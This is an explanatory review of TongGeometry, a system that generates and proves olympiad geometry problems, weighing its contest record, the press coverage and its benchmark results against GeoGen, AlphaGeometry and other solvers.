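In the preprint, Zhang and colleagues call the contest a qualifying competition for the Chinese national team. The heading on the exam, in translation, is "2024 National High School League, Beijing division, preliminary, second test". Contestants had two hours and 50 minutes to solve four problems, one each on inequalities, geometry, match scheduling and prime factors. The geometry problem was worth 40 of the 180 points, the same as the first problem, and the last two were worth 50 each.

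A preliminary comes before the league itself. According to the encyclopaedia article *Chinese Mathematical Olympiad*, provincial mathematics societies often hold such tests to decide who may enter the league, and the tests are not part of the official selection of the IMO team. Several stages follow:

1. The national league takes place in September and decides which students each province sends to the Chinese Mathematical Olympiad. In 2023 the provinces had about 550 places between them.
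2. The highest scorers at that olympiad form the national training squad. The Chinese Mathematical Society (2017), in *全国高中数学联赛*, put their number at about 30.
3. Training camps reduce the squad to the national team. In the cycle before the exam with TongGeometry's problem, the second camp ended on 29 March 2024, and two students from Beijing made the team, according to Peking University's *北京代表队二人入选第 65 届 IMO 中国国家队* (2024).

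One of those two students, Xianbang Wang, won a gold medal at the 2024 IMO and later checked TongGeometry's proofs of that year's Problem 4.

"National team qualifying exam" is therefore a generous description of the preliminary. A Beijing student may have to pass it to advance towards the team, but it is the first stage, and the exams that pick the team come last. It is still a real exam for strong students, and its organisers chose this problem when they could have used another.

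### Two problems on the USEMO shortlist

The preprint also reproduces Chen's reply to the six USEMO submissions. He wrote that he would "try p4 + p5 and see how it goes", with an answer in about two months, and returned the other four problems for the team to use elsewhere. He left out problem 6 because he already had many geometry problems of similar difficulty and did not want to overwhelm his small review panel. Before the team's problems arrived, about half of that year's shortlist was already geometry, most of it hard.

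The exam took place on 26 and 27 October 2024, and 59 students handed in at least one paper. The official report, *The 6th US Ersatz Math Olympiad* (Chen, 2025), lists nine people and TongGeometry as authors with at least one problem on the shortlist. Five people wrote the six exam problems, including the two geometry problems, which Matsvei Zorka and Kornpholkrit Weraarchakul proposed.

Chen does not explain in his letter or his report why the two TongGeometry problems did not make the exam. An exam has room for only about two geometry problems, so others may have been chosen instead. The reviewers may also have disliked the TongGeometry problems. Without the reviewers' ratings, the shortlisting shows only that an experienced organiser thought two of the six problems were worth his reviewers' time.

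Chen told the team that he had edited the statements of problems 4 to 6 "a lot", and these include both shortlisted problems. The preprint contains the letter but not the file with his edits, so readers can't see how far the shortlisted versions differ from the team's originals.

Problem 5 shows what an editor might want to change. As worded in the preprint, it starts with a scalene triangle ABC and the parallelograms ABCD and ACBE. The circles centred at D and E both pass through A. A line through A meets the circle centred at D again at P and the circle centred at E again at Q. P′ is the reflection of P in C, and Q′ is the reflection of Q in B. The lines DC and EB meet at F. The question is what condition PQ and AF must satisfy for D, E, Q′ and P′ to lie on one circle.

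The expected answer is presumably that PQ is perpendicular to AF, but the four points also lie on a circle when PQ runs along AF. The triangle from the earlier example has A = (1, 3), B = (0, 0) and C = (4, 0), so D = (5, 3), E = (−3, 3) and F = (3, −3). When PQ runs along AF, Q′ = (−0.2, −5.4) and P′ = (6.2, −0.6). When PQ is perpendicular to AF, these two points swap names, so the circle is the same, with centre (1, −1/3). An exam with this wording would need a rule for marking contestants who find only one of the two lines. Asking for a proof that the points lie on a circle when PQ is perpendicular to AF avoids this difficulty.

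Editing can introduce errors as well. Chen reports that problem 3 of the 2024 exam, written by a person, was wrong for some triangles because he overlooked something while rewording it. No contestant noticed, and he later added the condition that the triangle is acute. Whoever wrote the problem, a program that can draw figures could test the edited statement on thousands of random triangles and report any for which the claim fails.

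USEMO doesn't select a national team. *Team selection*, a page from MOP, the American team's training camp, lists the exams that count towards selection, and USEMO is not among them. In his blog post *USEMO sign-ups are open*, vEnhance (2020) wrote that the contest aims to develop interest and ability in mathematics rather than measure it. Zhang and colleagues call USEMO a "top civil olympiad", which is fair if "civil" means that it has no official role.

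### The contest's sponsor

Peking University's CoRe Lab sponsored USEMO in 2024, and USEMO thanked it on the contest papers for both days. Yixin Zhu directs the lab, according to the Peking University staff page *Yixin Zhu*. Zhu is also a corresponding author of both the preprint and the journal article on TongGeometry.

No published document connects the sponsorship with the shortlisting or gives the date of the sponsorship agreement. Chen names the laboratory in his report and put none of the team's problems on the exam. He says the sponsorship encouraged him to open the contest to students outside the United States. In the preprint, Zhang and colleagues declare no competing interests and do not mention the sponsorship. Readers who treat the shortlisting as an independent judgement of the problems would want to know about the sponsorship.

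The laboratory sponsored the contest again in 2025, when 139 students took part. *The 7th US Ersatz Math Olympiad* (Chen, 2025) lists more than 20 authors shortlisted that year, and TongGeometry is not among them. Chen's report does not list unsuccessful authors, so it is unclear whether the team submitted any problems.

### How the abstract and the press told it

The main text of the preprint accurately reports that one problem was used in Beijing and two were shortlisted for USEMO. The preprint's abstract combines them as three proposals "selected in real competitions". Zhang and colleagues go a little further in the journal article's abstract, writing that three discoveries "were selected for regional mathematical olympiads, appearing in" an exam in China and an olympiad in the United States. No TongGeometry problem appeared on the American exam, so the wording is defensible only if being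 shortlisted counts as appearing in an olympiad, and few readers would take it that way.

Newspapers then expanded on the abstract. The Star's *Chinese AI goes next level in geometry*, a South China Morning Post story, first reports that three problems "appeared" in the two contests. Several paragraphs later, it gives the correct figures of one selected and two shortlisted. Yang wrote that the two contests had officially selected all three problems, and that original problems by an AI had never before entered a high-level human competition. Earlier programs, however, had already found problems that exams used. China Daily assigned all three to the "2024 Chinese Mathematical Olympiad (Beijing District)", but two were USEMO problems, and the Beijing contest is a preliminary two stages before the Chinese Mathematical Olympiad.

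Three exam problems from ten submissions would be an excellent record for any author. One in ten is respectable, but a single selection can depend heavily on which other problems the organisers had to choose from that year. Nobody has published how many geometry problems the Beijing organisers received, or whether they knew that a program had produced this one.

### A known lemma among the ten

The first Beijing submission was the known lemma from the earlier examples: if O is the centre of the circle through B, C and the orthocentre H, then the midpoint of AO is N, the centre of the circle through the feet of the altitudes. In their supplement, Zhang and colleagues derive it from the nine-point circle and the fact that O is the reflection of the circumcentre of ABC in BC.

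The rediscovery reflects well on the search, which started from a bare triangle and reached a fact that geometers have found worth remembering. But submitting it was a mistake, because the competition wanted new problems, and neither the scoring rules nor two very strong students had screened it out. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether they recognised the lemma before or after they sent it in.

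Checking whether a theorem is new takes more than searching for its wording, because the same fact can be stated in many ways. Let K be the circumcentre of ABC. N is the midpoint of both HK and AO, so A, K, O and H are the corners of a parallelogram. A textbook is more likely to state that AH and KO are parallel and equal in length, or that AH is twice the distance from K to BC. Neither version mentions N or the feet of the altitudes, so a search for the team's wording would miss both. But anyone who knew either one could finish the problem in a line or two.

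The team could use TongGeometry's deductive database for a better check by writing known lemmas as rules, rerunning the engine on each candidate with those rules added, and setting aside any candidate whose proof shrinks to a few steps. With the parallelogram among its rules, the engine would prove the Beijing submission almost immediately. This check would only catch problems close to a lemma on the list, and somebody would have to compile the list first.

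The lemma also gives some reason to doubt that the other nine problems are all new. Zhang and colleagues don't describe searching the literature for them, so one or two may be old as well. The Beijing organisers' choice of the exam problem is weak evidence that it was new to them.

### A weekly competition for students

A preliminary system based on TongGeometry also supplies problems for a weekly student competition outside the official contests, and coaches edit them before use. This use suits the system better than submitting problems to an exam that needs one or two geometry problems a year. A training group gets through problems quickly, and students can look up the solutions to past competition problems online. A newly generated problem is less likely to have a published solution, though the nine-point lemma shows that this isn't guaranteed. Training problems also don't have to meet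 the standard of an exam, so a known lemma that would be useless to the Beijing organisers can be a good exercise.

In the abstract of the journal article, Zhang and colleagues write that the deployment "demonstrates practical applications". A weekly competition shows that coaches can regularly get usable problems from the system, which ten hand-picked submissions could not show. The abstract contains no results on whether students learn more from these problems. To test this, a coach could randomly divide a group in half, train one half on generated problems and the other on past olympiad problems for the same number of hours, and give both the same unseen test.

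The benefit for coaches would be easier to measure. If a coach needs an hour to repair a generated problem and could have written one in the same time, the system saves no time. Chen's experience with problems 4 to 6 suggests that the repairs can be substantial. The weekly competition could produce better evidence on this than the ten submissions did if the coaches record how many problems they read for each one they use, what they change, and how many students solve the result. A year of records would cover about fifty rounds, with ordinary coaches selecting the problems and students' answers showing how hard each one was.

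## Other programs that pose geometry problems

Computers were generating geometry theorems by 1993. GeoGen, a program Patrik Bak wrote for his master's thesis in 2020, found problems that reached olympiads four years before TongGeometry's did. Zhang and colleagues, whom Bak later advised, called GeoGen the only known program that could propose olympiad geometry problems automatically.

### How GeoGen finds a theorem

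GeoGen starts from a simple figure, such as a triangle, and keeps adding points, lines and circles. To find theorems, it gives the figure coordinates, measures it to find properties such as two circles that touch, and checks whether they still hold in other random versions of the figure. By Bak's rule of thumb, a property that holds in five random figures always holds.

One of the theorems it found became G6, the sixth geometry problem on the 2020 IMO shortlist. In a triangle ABC with AB shorter than AC, let I be the incentre and J the excentre opposite A, and let the incircle touch BC at D. The line AD meets BJ at E and CJ at F. The contestant must prove that the circle through A, I and D touches the circle through J, E and F.

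For A = (1, 3), B = (0, 0) and C = (4, 0), the radii of the two circles are about 6.605 and 1.132, and their centres are about 7.737 apart. The distance equals the sum of the radii, so the circles touch in this triangle. A coincidence would almost certainly disappear in the next random triangle, because the property is an equation in the coordinates, and an equation that isn't true for every triangle is true for only a vanishingly small share of them. The main danger is that, because of rounding, a program may mistake two very close numbers for equal ones. The same test would have exposed the misprinted goal AI = DI in the TongGeometry article.

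Measuring shows that a theorem is true but doesn't explain why. GeoGen has a prover, but Bak uses it to discard theorems. He wanted the hardest problems and reasoned that a theorem his program could prove wasn't hard enough. The prover therefore has to eliminate easy theorems quickly, but it shouldn't be too powerful. A prover as strong as AlphaGeometry would eliminate most of the problems an olympiad might want. GeoGen then ranks the remaining theorems by four features that Bak chose from his experience of writing problems. It can also write the problem statement and draw the figure.

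TongGeometry has a proof of every problem it keeps. A theorem that survives GeoGen's filter may need an auxiliary point or a rule that the prover lacks, and nobody knows which until someone solves it. Zhang and colleagues call GeoGen a "theorem guesser" for this reason. Problems proposed to competitions need solutions, so a person has to find them for GeoGen's theorems.

### GeoGen's contest record

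Bak lists seven problems that he created with the program's help, besides many easier ones for local competitions in the Czech Republic and Slovakia.

| Contest | Problem | Use of GeoGen's version |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2022 | Problem 4 | The program helped to create the problem |
| IMO shortlist 2020 | G6 | Unchanged |
| IMO shortlist 2020 | G3 | Generalised after someone had solved it |
| Iranian Geometry Olympiad 2020 | Advanced level, Problem 2 | Unchanged |
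| Middle European Mathematical Olympiad 2021 | Individual contest, Problem 3 | Generalised after someone had solved it |
| Czech-Polish-Slovak Match 2021 | Problem 2 | Unchanged |
| Czech-Polish-Slovak Match 2020 | Problem 1 | Slightly reworded |

Five of the seven problems appeared on exam papers. The other two stayed on the shortlist because the IMO used G2 and G9 as its geometry problems in 2020.

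The evidence for the program's part in these problems is mainly Bak's own account. Art of Problem Solving's *IMO Problems and Solutions* gives some support for the most important entry, Problem 4 in 2022. It lists Slovakia as the country that proposed the problem and Bak as the author of a Slovak problem on the 2018 exam, but it doesn't list an author or a program for the 2022 problem.

That problem also shows how much people may rework a computer's discovery. In *IMO 2022 Solutions*, the statement begins with a convex pentagon ABCDE in which BC = DE. A point T inside it satisfies TB = TD and TC = TE, and the angles ABT and TEA are equal. The line AB meets CD at P and CT at Q, the line AE meets CD at R and DT at S, and the contestant has to prove that P, Q, R and S lie on one circle. GeoGen builds figures one object at a time, but this statement describes T entirely through conditions, so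 someone probably reworked the program's version a good deal.

Problem G3 shows what people can add by solving a problem. In GeoGen's version, D is the reflection of B in the midpoint of AC, which makes ABCD a parallelogram. E and F are the reflections of A in the lines BC and CD. The segments AE and AF meet the line BD at K and L. The claim is that the circle through B, E and K touches the circle through D, F and L.

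One auxiliary point is enough for a proof. Let A′ be the reflection of A in BD.

- BA = BE by reflection, so the angles BAK and BEK are equal. Reflection in BD makes the angle BA′K equal to BAK as well. A′ therefore lies on the circle through B, E and K, and in the same way it lies on the circle through D, F and L.
- The two circles touch at A′ if the angles BKA′ and DLA′ add up to the angle BA′D. This follows from the rule for the angle between a tangent and a chord.
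- Reflected back in BD, the first two angles become two angles of the triangle AKL. They add up to 180 degrees minus the angle KAL.
- AK is perpendicular to BC and AL is perpendicular to CD, so the angle KAL is 180 degrees minus the angle BCD. The sum is therefore the angle BCD.
- The angle BA′D equals BAD by reflection. The circles touch if BAD = BCD.

The proof of GeoGen's theorem uses only one property of parallelograms, that opposite angles are equal. The shortlisted problem assumes only a convex quadrilateral with equal angles at A and C and obtuse angles at B and D. This is a better theorem, and a harder problem, because the contestant can no longer use parallel sides.

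TongGeometry's problem on the Beijing exam also had a condition that its proof doesn't need, but that condition stayed in the statement. Someone who has to find a proof has a good chance of noticing which conditions it uses. When a program supplies the proof, people lose this chance to notice an unneeded condition and improve the problem.

### Generators for school geometry

Other programs pose easier problems. Bagai, Shanbhogue, Żytkow and Chou published *Automatic theorem generation in plane geometry* in 1993. Botana, Kovács and Recio describe it as a systematic method for discovering theorems that builds on Wu's algebraic method. Such a program can check its theorems, but the check is a calculation that a student would not hand in as a solution.

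Botana and colleagues built their own Automated Geometer on GeoGebra, a widely used program for drawing geometric figures. A user opens a construction in a web page, and the program searches it for points on one line, parallel or perpendicular lines, isosceles triangles and similar relations. It can also add new objects and search again. The user can restrict the types of relation to limit the number of combinations. GeoGebra also has more interactive tools. Kovács and Recio explain in *GeoGebra Reasoning Tools for Humans and for Automatons* that these require a person to choose the objects to compare or the statement to prove.

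*Synthesis of Geometry Proof Problems* (Alvin, Gulwani and colleagues, 2014) describes a program that generates proof problems from existing figures. Given 110 figures from popular geometry textbooks, it generated an average of about 443 problems per figure in 4.7 seconds. The paper calls the method semi-automated because a user supplies the figure. Starting from textbook figures avoids the hardest part of TongGeometry's search, since a textbook author has already found a figure with something in it to prove.

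Henz's *Automated Generation of Questions in Formal Domains*, from a project in Singapore, describes a program that generates high school geometry questions and also solves them, with proofs. A teacher can specify the objects, concepts and theorems that a question should cover. For example, a teacher who has just taught similar triangles can get a question on them for the next day, even if it would be too easy for an olympiad contestant.

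### Problems as training data

The largest generators produce problems for training other programs. AlphaGeometry extracts problems much as TongGeometry does, but from random figures. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGeometry* calls this process "symbolic deduction and traceback".

Even a program that draws diagrams at random may be influenced by olympiad problems, since someone has to choose which constructions it can use. In a discussion titled *AlphaGeometry*, which van Doorn (2024) opened among users of the proof language Lean, Junyan Xu pointed out that the language model hadn't seen any IMO problems, but that those problems might have influenced the design of the generator.

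For AlphaGeometry2, DeepMind's researchers kept the random figures but made them about twice as large. They also balanced the data so that about half the examples need an auxiliary construction, up from 9%. Testing every subset of the auxiliary points was too slow for the larger figures. The new method removes one point at a time and puts it back only if the engine can no longer prove the goal, so ten auxiliary points take about ten further runs of the engine.

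The faster method guarantees that no remaining point can be removed on its own, but it may miss the smallest set. Suppose a proof needs either J alone or both K and L. If the program tries to remove J first, it succeeds, and then both K and L have to stay.

*GenesisGeo*, from Zhejiang University and several partners, reproduces AlphaGeometry's method with some guidance in the drawing. The program starts with a basic shape such as a triangle or rectangle and adds some free points. It then adds points with more properties, choosing with equal probability between intersecting two lines or circles and using a single command such as "orthocentre". Before each step it checks that the construction is possible, so it doesn't waste time on figures it can't finish.

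Its filters remove many of the roundabout facts that a deduction engine produces. They drop an equality between two ratios if it reduces to an equality between two lengths, and an equality between two angles if it only shows that two lines are parallel. A filter of this kind should also remove BAI = BAD, the disguised version of the theorem about the median and the incircle.

But a problem can pass these filters and still be far too easy for a competition. The sample problem in *GenesisGeo* concerns a triangle ABD. The bisectors of the angles at A and D meet at E, and F and G are the feet of the perpendiculars from E to AB and BD. The goal is to prove that EF = EG. The proof adds an auxiliary point H, the foot of the perpendicular from E to AD. Since E lies on the bisector at A, EF = EH, and since it lies on the bisector at D, EH = EG. This is the textbook proof that the incentre is equally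 far from all three sides. It is still a good training example because it teaches a model to draw the third perpendicular.

A training set can contain millions of such exercises without harm, but they have no value as proposed problems, so TongGeometry's symmetry map, statistics and replay buffer matter more for posing problems than for training a solver. Human authors use similar guidance. Evan Chen, writing as vEnhance, spent two fruitless hours on figures such as the line from the orthocentre to the point where a mixtilinear incircle touches the circumcircle. He had much more success when he started from a known fact, such as that the incircle and an excircle touch BC at equal distances from B and C, and transformed it into an equivalent one.

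### How the generators compare

| System | What supports a theorem | Auxiliary constructions | Symmetry | Contest use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoGen | Measurement in random figures | Left to people | Present in all three IMO-related problems | Five exam problems and two on the IMO shortlist |
| AlphaGeometry | Machine proof | In 9% of examples | Rare | None known |
| AlphaGeometry2 | Machine proof | In about half of examples | Not imposed | None known |
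| GenesisGeo | Machine proof | In about 14% of problems | Not imposed | None known |
| TongGeometry | Machine proof | In every problem kept | Imposed by the symmetry map | One exam problem and two on the USEMO shortlist |

GeoGen's problems support Zhang and colleagues' view that olympiad geometry typically needs symmetry. In G6, swapping B and C also swaps E and F and leaves both circles unchanged. In G3, swapping B and D swaps the two circles. In the pentagon problem, swapping B with E and C with D leaves the conditions and the goal unchanged.

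TongGeometry produced 6.7 billion problems, far more than the three million or so with auxiliary constructions in *GenesisGeo*. But the smaller set took only 50 processor threads and seven days, or about 360 problems per thread-hour. TongGeometry produced about 900 per core-hour, and AlphaGeometry little more than one per processor-hour. These rates are only a rough guide because the hardware and the ways of counting differ, but they suggest that much of TongGeometry's lead over GenesisGeo comes from the size of its computer. GenesisGeo's engine is 120 times faster than the one it was developed from, and its filters don't require a problem to be interesting.

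The GenesisGeo team has also released its 21.8 million problems, so anyone can search them for duplicates, known lemmas and unnecessary auxiliary points. TongGeometry's collection would need the same check before anyone could say how many of its problems are new, but according to *GenesisGeo*, it was still not public in 2025.

### Was TongGeometry first?

Yang claimed that TongGeometry was the first AI whose original problems had entered a high-level human competition, and the first system able both to pose and to solve problems.

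GeoGen's record contradicts the claim about competitions. Its problems appeared on exam papers in 2020 and 2021, and a problem it helped create appeared on the 2022 IMO paper. The 2024 Beijing exam that used TongGeometry's problem was a regional preliminary.

TongGeometry's language models help it solve problems, but they didn't choose the figures in its search for new ones. That search used fixed rules and statistics from 196 past problems. One possible defence is that GeoGen isn't AI because it has no trained model, but a definition of AI that includes TongGeometry's search and excludes GeoGen would depend almost entirely on those statistics.

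Another defence is that people shaped GeoGen's problems. This applies to the IMO problem and the two generalised ones, but not to the three that Bak reports as unchanged, two of which were on exam papers. People also helped to choose TongGeometry's submissions.

The claim about posing and solving is too broad. Henz's program generates and proves school problems, and AlphaGeometry generated millions of theorems with proofs before it solved any IMO problems. Zhang and colleagues are more careful than the newspaper. They write in their preprint that "few" computational methods had both proposed problems and rigorously verified them.

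TongGeometry appears to be the first program to find an olympiad-style problem that was used in a competition and to prove it with its own auxiliary construction. GeoGen's problems were used in more prestigious contests, but people had to supply the proofs. The researchers haven't published TongGeometry's proof of the Beijing problem, so this claim relies on their description of how the system works. Publishing the proof would confirm or refute this, and would show whether the program used the unnecessary parallel line.

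## Geometry solvers trained on generated problems

Every problem in TongGeometry's collection comes with an auxiliary construction that completes its proof. The team trained a language model on these problems to suggest auxiliary constructions for problems written by people. The deduction engine, rather than the model, finds the proof once the figure contains the right points.

### From a problem to a training example

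In each training example, the input is the context and the goal, and the output is the auxiliary construction. For the problem about the median and the incircle, the input would list the actions that draw D, E, F, G, H and I, followed by the goal that A, I and D lie on one line. The output would be the two actions that draw J and K. Training adjusts the model to assign a higher probability to this output given this input.

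One problem can provide several training examples. The model can learn to draw J from the original figure, and then to draw K once J is there. The same problem can train a second model to predict how many constructions are still needed: two at the start, one after J and none after K.

TongGeometry uses both a *policy model*, which suggests the next auxiliary construction, and a *value model*, which estimates how many more are needed. They have 1.3 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. AlphaGeometry's model has 151 million, according to *GenesisGeo*.

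TongGeometry's models probably learned from roughly 1% of the 6.7 billion problems in the collection. The training data came to about 10 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. Spread over all the problems, that would be about one and a half tokens each, which is far too few. Spread over the 70.7 million distinct configurations, it would be about 141 each, a plausible length for a training example. ByteDance's Seed-Geometry has a similar ratio, with 38 billion tokens for 230 million problems, or about 165 each.

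In the first stage of training, a placeholder replaces the goal, so the model has to learn which additions tend to be useful in a figure, whatever the question is. Later examples include the real goal. ByteDance's researchers left the goal out altogether, which according to *Seed-Prover* made both training and solving more manageable. Leaving it out can work because one auxiliary construction often serves many goals.

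Most auxiliary constructions in generated data are short. In GenesisGeo's training set, for example, about 90% of the problems need only one extra point. A model trained on such data has relatively few longer constructions to learn from, so TongGeometry rebalances its examples to give long ones more weight. This increases how often the rare cases appear in training but doesn't add new ones.

### How the models search for a proof

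To solve a problem, TongGeometry first runs its deduction engine on the figure as given. If the engine doesn't reach the goal, the policy model suggests constructions, and the engine checks whether any of them leads to a proof. If none does, the program keeps the most promising extended figures and repeats the process. This method, called beam search, considers 256 candidates and keeps 64 in TongGeometry.

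Deciding which 64 to keep is difficult. A program with only a policy model can rank candidates by probability, but a likely construction isn't always useful. In the median problem, the engine can't complete the proof with J alone, so its failure doesn't distinguish the figure with J from one with an irrelevant midpoint. A good value model would estimate that the figure with J needs one more construction, and the program would keep it.

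ByteDance's researchers also trained both models, but dropped the value model because large errors in its estimates could worsen the results of an extensive search. One likely reason is that the value model is more likely to overrate some bad figures in a larger search, and the program then keeps those figures. Seed-Geometry ranks its candidates by the policy model's probabilities alone.

### Results on two benchmarks

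The team tested TongGeometry on IMO-AG-30, a set of IMO problems that Trinh and colleagues had compiled for AlphaGeometry, and on MO-TG-225, a larger set that the team compiled from various olympiads.

| System | IMO-AG-30 | MO-TG-225 |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry | 25 | 102 |
| TongGeometry, deduction only | 18 | 101 |
| TongGeometry with the policy model | 28 | 177 |
| TongGeometry with both models | 30 | 183 |

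Most of the gain comes from the policy model, which helped to solve 76 of the 124 problems in the larger set that deduction had missed. The value model added a net six on that set and two on the smaller one, making the smaller set's score perfect. Those two problems are weak evidence that a second model is worth having, especially as adding one didn't help ByteDance.

On the larger set, TongGeometry's engine without any language model did about as well as the complete AlphaGeometry system. Part of the difference between the two complete systems therefore comes from the rules of deduction rather than from the training problems.

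TongGeometry ran on 32 Intel Core i9 processor cores and one Nvidia RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card. It took at most 38 minutes on each of the 30 IMO problems. IMO contestants have an average of 90 minutes per problem.

China Daily overstated this result when it reported that the system can solve every IMO geometry problem since 2000 within 38 minutes. The system's language can't express all of these problems. IMO-AG-30 stops at 2022, and its 30 entries come from 28 problems, two of which are split into halves. The newspaper also contrasted TongGeometry's single graphics card with the "massive computing clusters" that it said AlphaGeometry needs. A single card is enough to solve problems, but generating the training problems took a large cluster too.

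According to the preprint's abstract, the system outperformed gold medallists. In the journal article, Zhang and colleagues make the more careful claim that it outperformed "average top human competitors on this specific dataset".

### A test set from the same pool

The team describes MO-TG-225 as coming from the pool of 196 olympiad problems that also supplied the search statistics. A set of 225 problems can't come from a pool of 196 unless some count more than once. Splitting problems into parts might explain the difference, but it would have to add at least 29 entries, or 15%, even if the team used the whole pool. Splitting adds only 7% in IMO-AG-30. The figure of 196 may also be a mistake, or it may cover only part of the pool.

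Statistics from the test problems helped guide the generator, so the models practised on figures that resembled the test in style. This is much less serious than training on the test problems, because a count of midpoints and incircles doesn't reveal the solution to any problem. But it could still raise the score, and nobody outside the team can tell by how much without the formula for the statistics. The team could measure the effect by taking the statistics from half of the pool and testing on the other half.

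Problems written after a system was built avoid this difficulty. Seed-Geometry and InternGeometry solved Problem 2 from the 2025 IMO. Seed-Geometry did so within two seconds, after people had translated the problem into its language. TongGeometry proved Problem 4 from the 2024 IMO, which was held five months before the preprint appeared, but one problem is little evidence of its success rate.

AlphaGeometry's score on MO-TG-225 may also understate its ability. Each team presumably built its test set from problems that its own language expresses well, and translating a problem into another system's language can lose information or make the problem clumsier. AlphaGeometry solved 83% of its own team's set but only 45% of the TongGeometry team's.

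### How much a simple rule can do

Rules for choosing auxiliary points can come close to the trained models on IMO-AG-30. Duan and colleagues' rule, which favours points on extra lines or circles, solved as many problems as TongGeometry's policy model. It runs on ordinary processors without a neural network.

A later version of *GenesisGeo* allows a fuller comparison because it uses the same deduction engine with several ways of choosing auxiliary points. It uses IMO-AG-30 and two larger problem sets. IMO-95 also contains other IMO problems, and HAGeo-409 mixes school and olympiad problems, five of which the researchers left out.

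| GenesisGeo's engine with | IMO-AG-30 | IMO-95 | HAGeo-409 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No auxiliary points | 16 | 2 | 103 |
| Points chosen by Duan and colleagues' method | 26 | 59 | 270 |
| A language model | 28 | 59 | 270 |
| A model that also sees the diagram | 29 | 63 | 278 |

On the two larger sets, the language model did no better than the rule, although its search was larger. Its settings multiply to 65,536 model suggestions, against 8,192 engine runs for the rule, but the GenesisGeo team warns that the two budgets aren't directly comparable. Showing the model a diagram helped a little. Duan and colleagues' solver, which uses a different engine, has the highest score listed for HAGeo-409, at 287, compared with 112 for AlphaGeometry.

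AlphaGeometry is therefore a weak baseline on broad sets of olympiad problems, and beating it by 81 problems on MO-TG-225 doesn't prove that TongGeometry's training problems were especially good. A stronger test would give TongGeometry's own engine auxiliary points chosen by a short rule and count how many of the 225 problems it solved. If it solved close to 183, the generated problems would have taught the models little beyond what the rule captures.

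### Problems that need several linked points

The problems TongGeometry still fails to solve tend to need several new points, each built on the last. The team suspects the training data is the cause, since the number of examples falls roughly exponentially as auxiliary constructions get longer.

The search makes this worse because the right figure must stay among the 64 in every round. If it has an 80% chance of staying in each round, the chance of success is 80% for a problem that needs one extra point, 33% for one that needs five, and 11% for one that needs ten.

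InternGeometry's solution to Problem 6 from the 2018 IMO is an example of such a chain. InternGeometry marks a point T on the diagonal AC of a quadrilateral ABCD so that the angles BDA and TDC are equal. It also marks a point where two circles cross, then reflects T in all four sides of the quadrilateral. Marking T achieves little without the reflections, so a program that judges each step separately has no good basis for continuing. AlphaGeometry2 didn't solve this problem.

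The later systems approach long chains differently:

- AlphaGeometry2 runs several beam searches at once and lets them share what they find. In some of them, the model may suggest any number of points in one step, which *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* says speeds up the search and in effect makes it deeper. The model still needs several calls in practice.
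- ByteDance's researchers tried generating the whole auxiliary construction in one go and got significantly worse results than with one point at a time.
- GenesisGeo adds each accepted point to the problem statement and then asks its model for the next one. The model thus always faces a problem that seems to need a single point, like most of its training examples.

The number of auxiliary points a problem needs also depends on the proof. AlphaGeometry2's researchers reported that Problem 6 from the 2008 IMO needs more than ten, but the GenesisGeo team found a proof with only two, which an IMO gold medallist checked. A solver that is weak at long chains of auxiliary points can therefore still solve such a problem if it happens to find a proof that needs fewer. TongGeometry also solved this problem, so its perfect score on IMO-AG-30 doesn't show that it can handle long chains.

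### InternGeometry and the order of difficulty

InternGeometry uses a general language model with 32 billion parameters instead of a small specialist model. At each step, the model reasons in ordinary language, then either adds a construction or proposes an intermediate claim for the deduction engine to prove. It uses the engine's response to choose the next step. An attempt can last 200 steps, so a memory component condenses the earlier ones. Zhao and colleagues gave the system 256 attempts at each problem in IMO-50, which covers all the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, and it solved 44 of the 50. The average gold medallist would have solved 40.9.

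Its training used only about 13,000 problems. Around 7,000 were existing problems with worked solutions, which taught the model how to use the engine. The other 6,000 or so were generated, and the model had to solve them itself through reinforcement learning. It attempted each problem several times, and training strengthened the steps that succeeded. A step earned a reward only if the whole proof worked and the step was useful. For instance, an auxiliary point counted only if it appeared in the finished proof.

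Such training depends on a mixture of success and failure. If every attempt fails, the program has no successful steps to strengthen, and if every attempt succeeds, it has nothing to compare them with. When the model solves a share *p* of its attempts, the average strength of the learning signal is

2√(*p*(1 − *p*)).

This equals 1 when half of the attempts succeed, 0.6 when one in ten succeeds, and 0.2 when one in a hundred does. Zhao and colleagues therefore adjusted the difficulty of the problems after every batch, measuring difficulty by the number of steps in the engine's proof. If the model's average reward was above one half, they made the next problems harder. Otherwise, they made them easier.

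They then tested this schedule against other choices, keeping the number of problems and training steps the same.

| Generated problems used after the initial training | Solved out of 50 |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| Hard problems only | 24 |
| Easy problems only | 29 |
| The same problems as in the full method, in no particular order | 38 |
| Difficulty adjusted to the model | 44 |

With the same amount of training, the choice of training problems changed the score by up to 20. Training only on hard problems was nearly useless because the model hardly ever solved one. Reordering the same problems changed the score by another six, though a gap of that size on a set of 50 could partly be luck.

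The agent's design mattered at least as much. InternGeometry solved only 20 problems without its condensed memory, and 35 when it could not propose intermediate claims. Making each attempt longer also helped more than making more attempts.

### Quantity or choice?

The number of training problems varies widely between solvers with similar scores. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* reports that AlphaGeometry2 solves 84% of the 50 IMO problems (42), compared with 54% (27) for its predecessor.

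| System | Training problems | Model parameters | IMO-AG-30 | IMO-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry | 100 million | 151 million | 25 | 27 |
| TongGeometry | Probably tens of millions | 1.3 billion | 30 | Not reported |
| AlphaGeometry2 | 300 million | 3.3 billion | 30 | 42 |
| Seed-Geometry | 230 million | Not reported | 30 | 43 |
| GenesisGeo, first version | 21.8 million | 0.6 billion | 24 | Not reported |
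| GenesisGeo, later version | 1 million | 2 billion | 29 | Not reported |
| InternGeometry | 13,000 | 32 billion | Not reported | 44 |

A geometry solver does not need a large collection of training problems to score well. InternGeometry did slightly better than AlphaGeometry2 with 0.004% as many training problems, and GenesisGeo improved while its training set shrank to less than a twentieth of its former size.

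But the systems in the table also differ in other ways, so the table can't establish that choosing problems well made up for having fewer of them. InternGeometry started from a large model already trained extensively in mathematics. GenesisGeo's later version used a bigger model that could process diagrams. All of its million training problems needed an auxiliary construction, while the first version had about three million such problems.

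The number of problems also understates how much data InternGeometry was trained on. It made many long attempts at each problem, so its training came to 1.91 billion tokens, or nearly 150,000 per problem. The total is about a fifth of TongGeometry's 10 billion tokens and 0.2% of AlphaGeometry2's trillion, compared with 0.004% of AlphaGeometry2's data when counted by problems.

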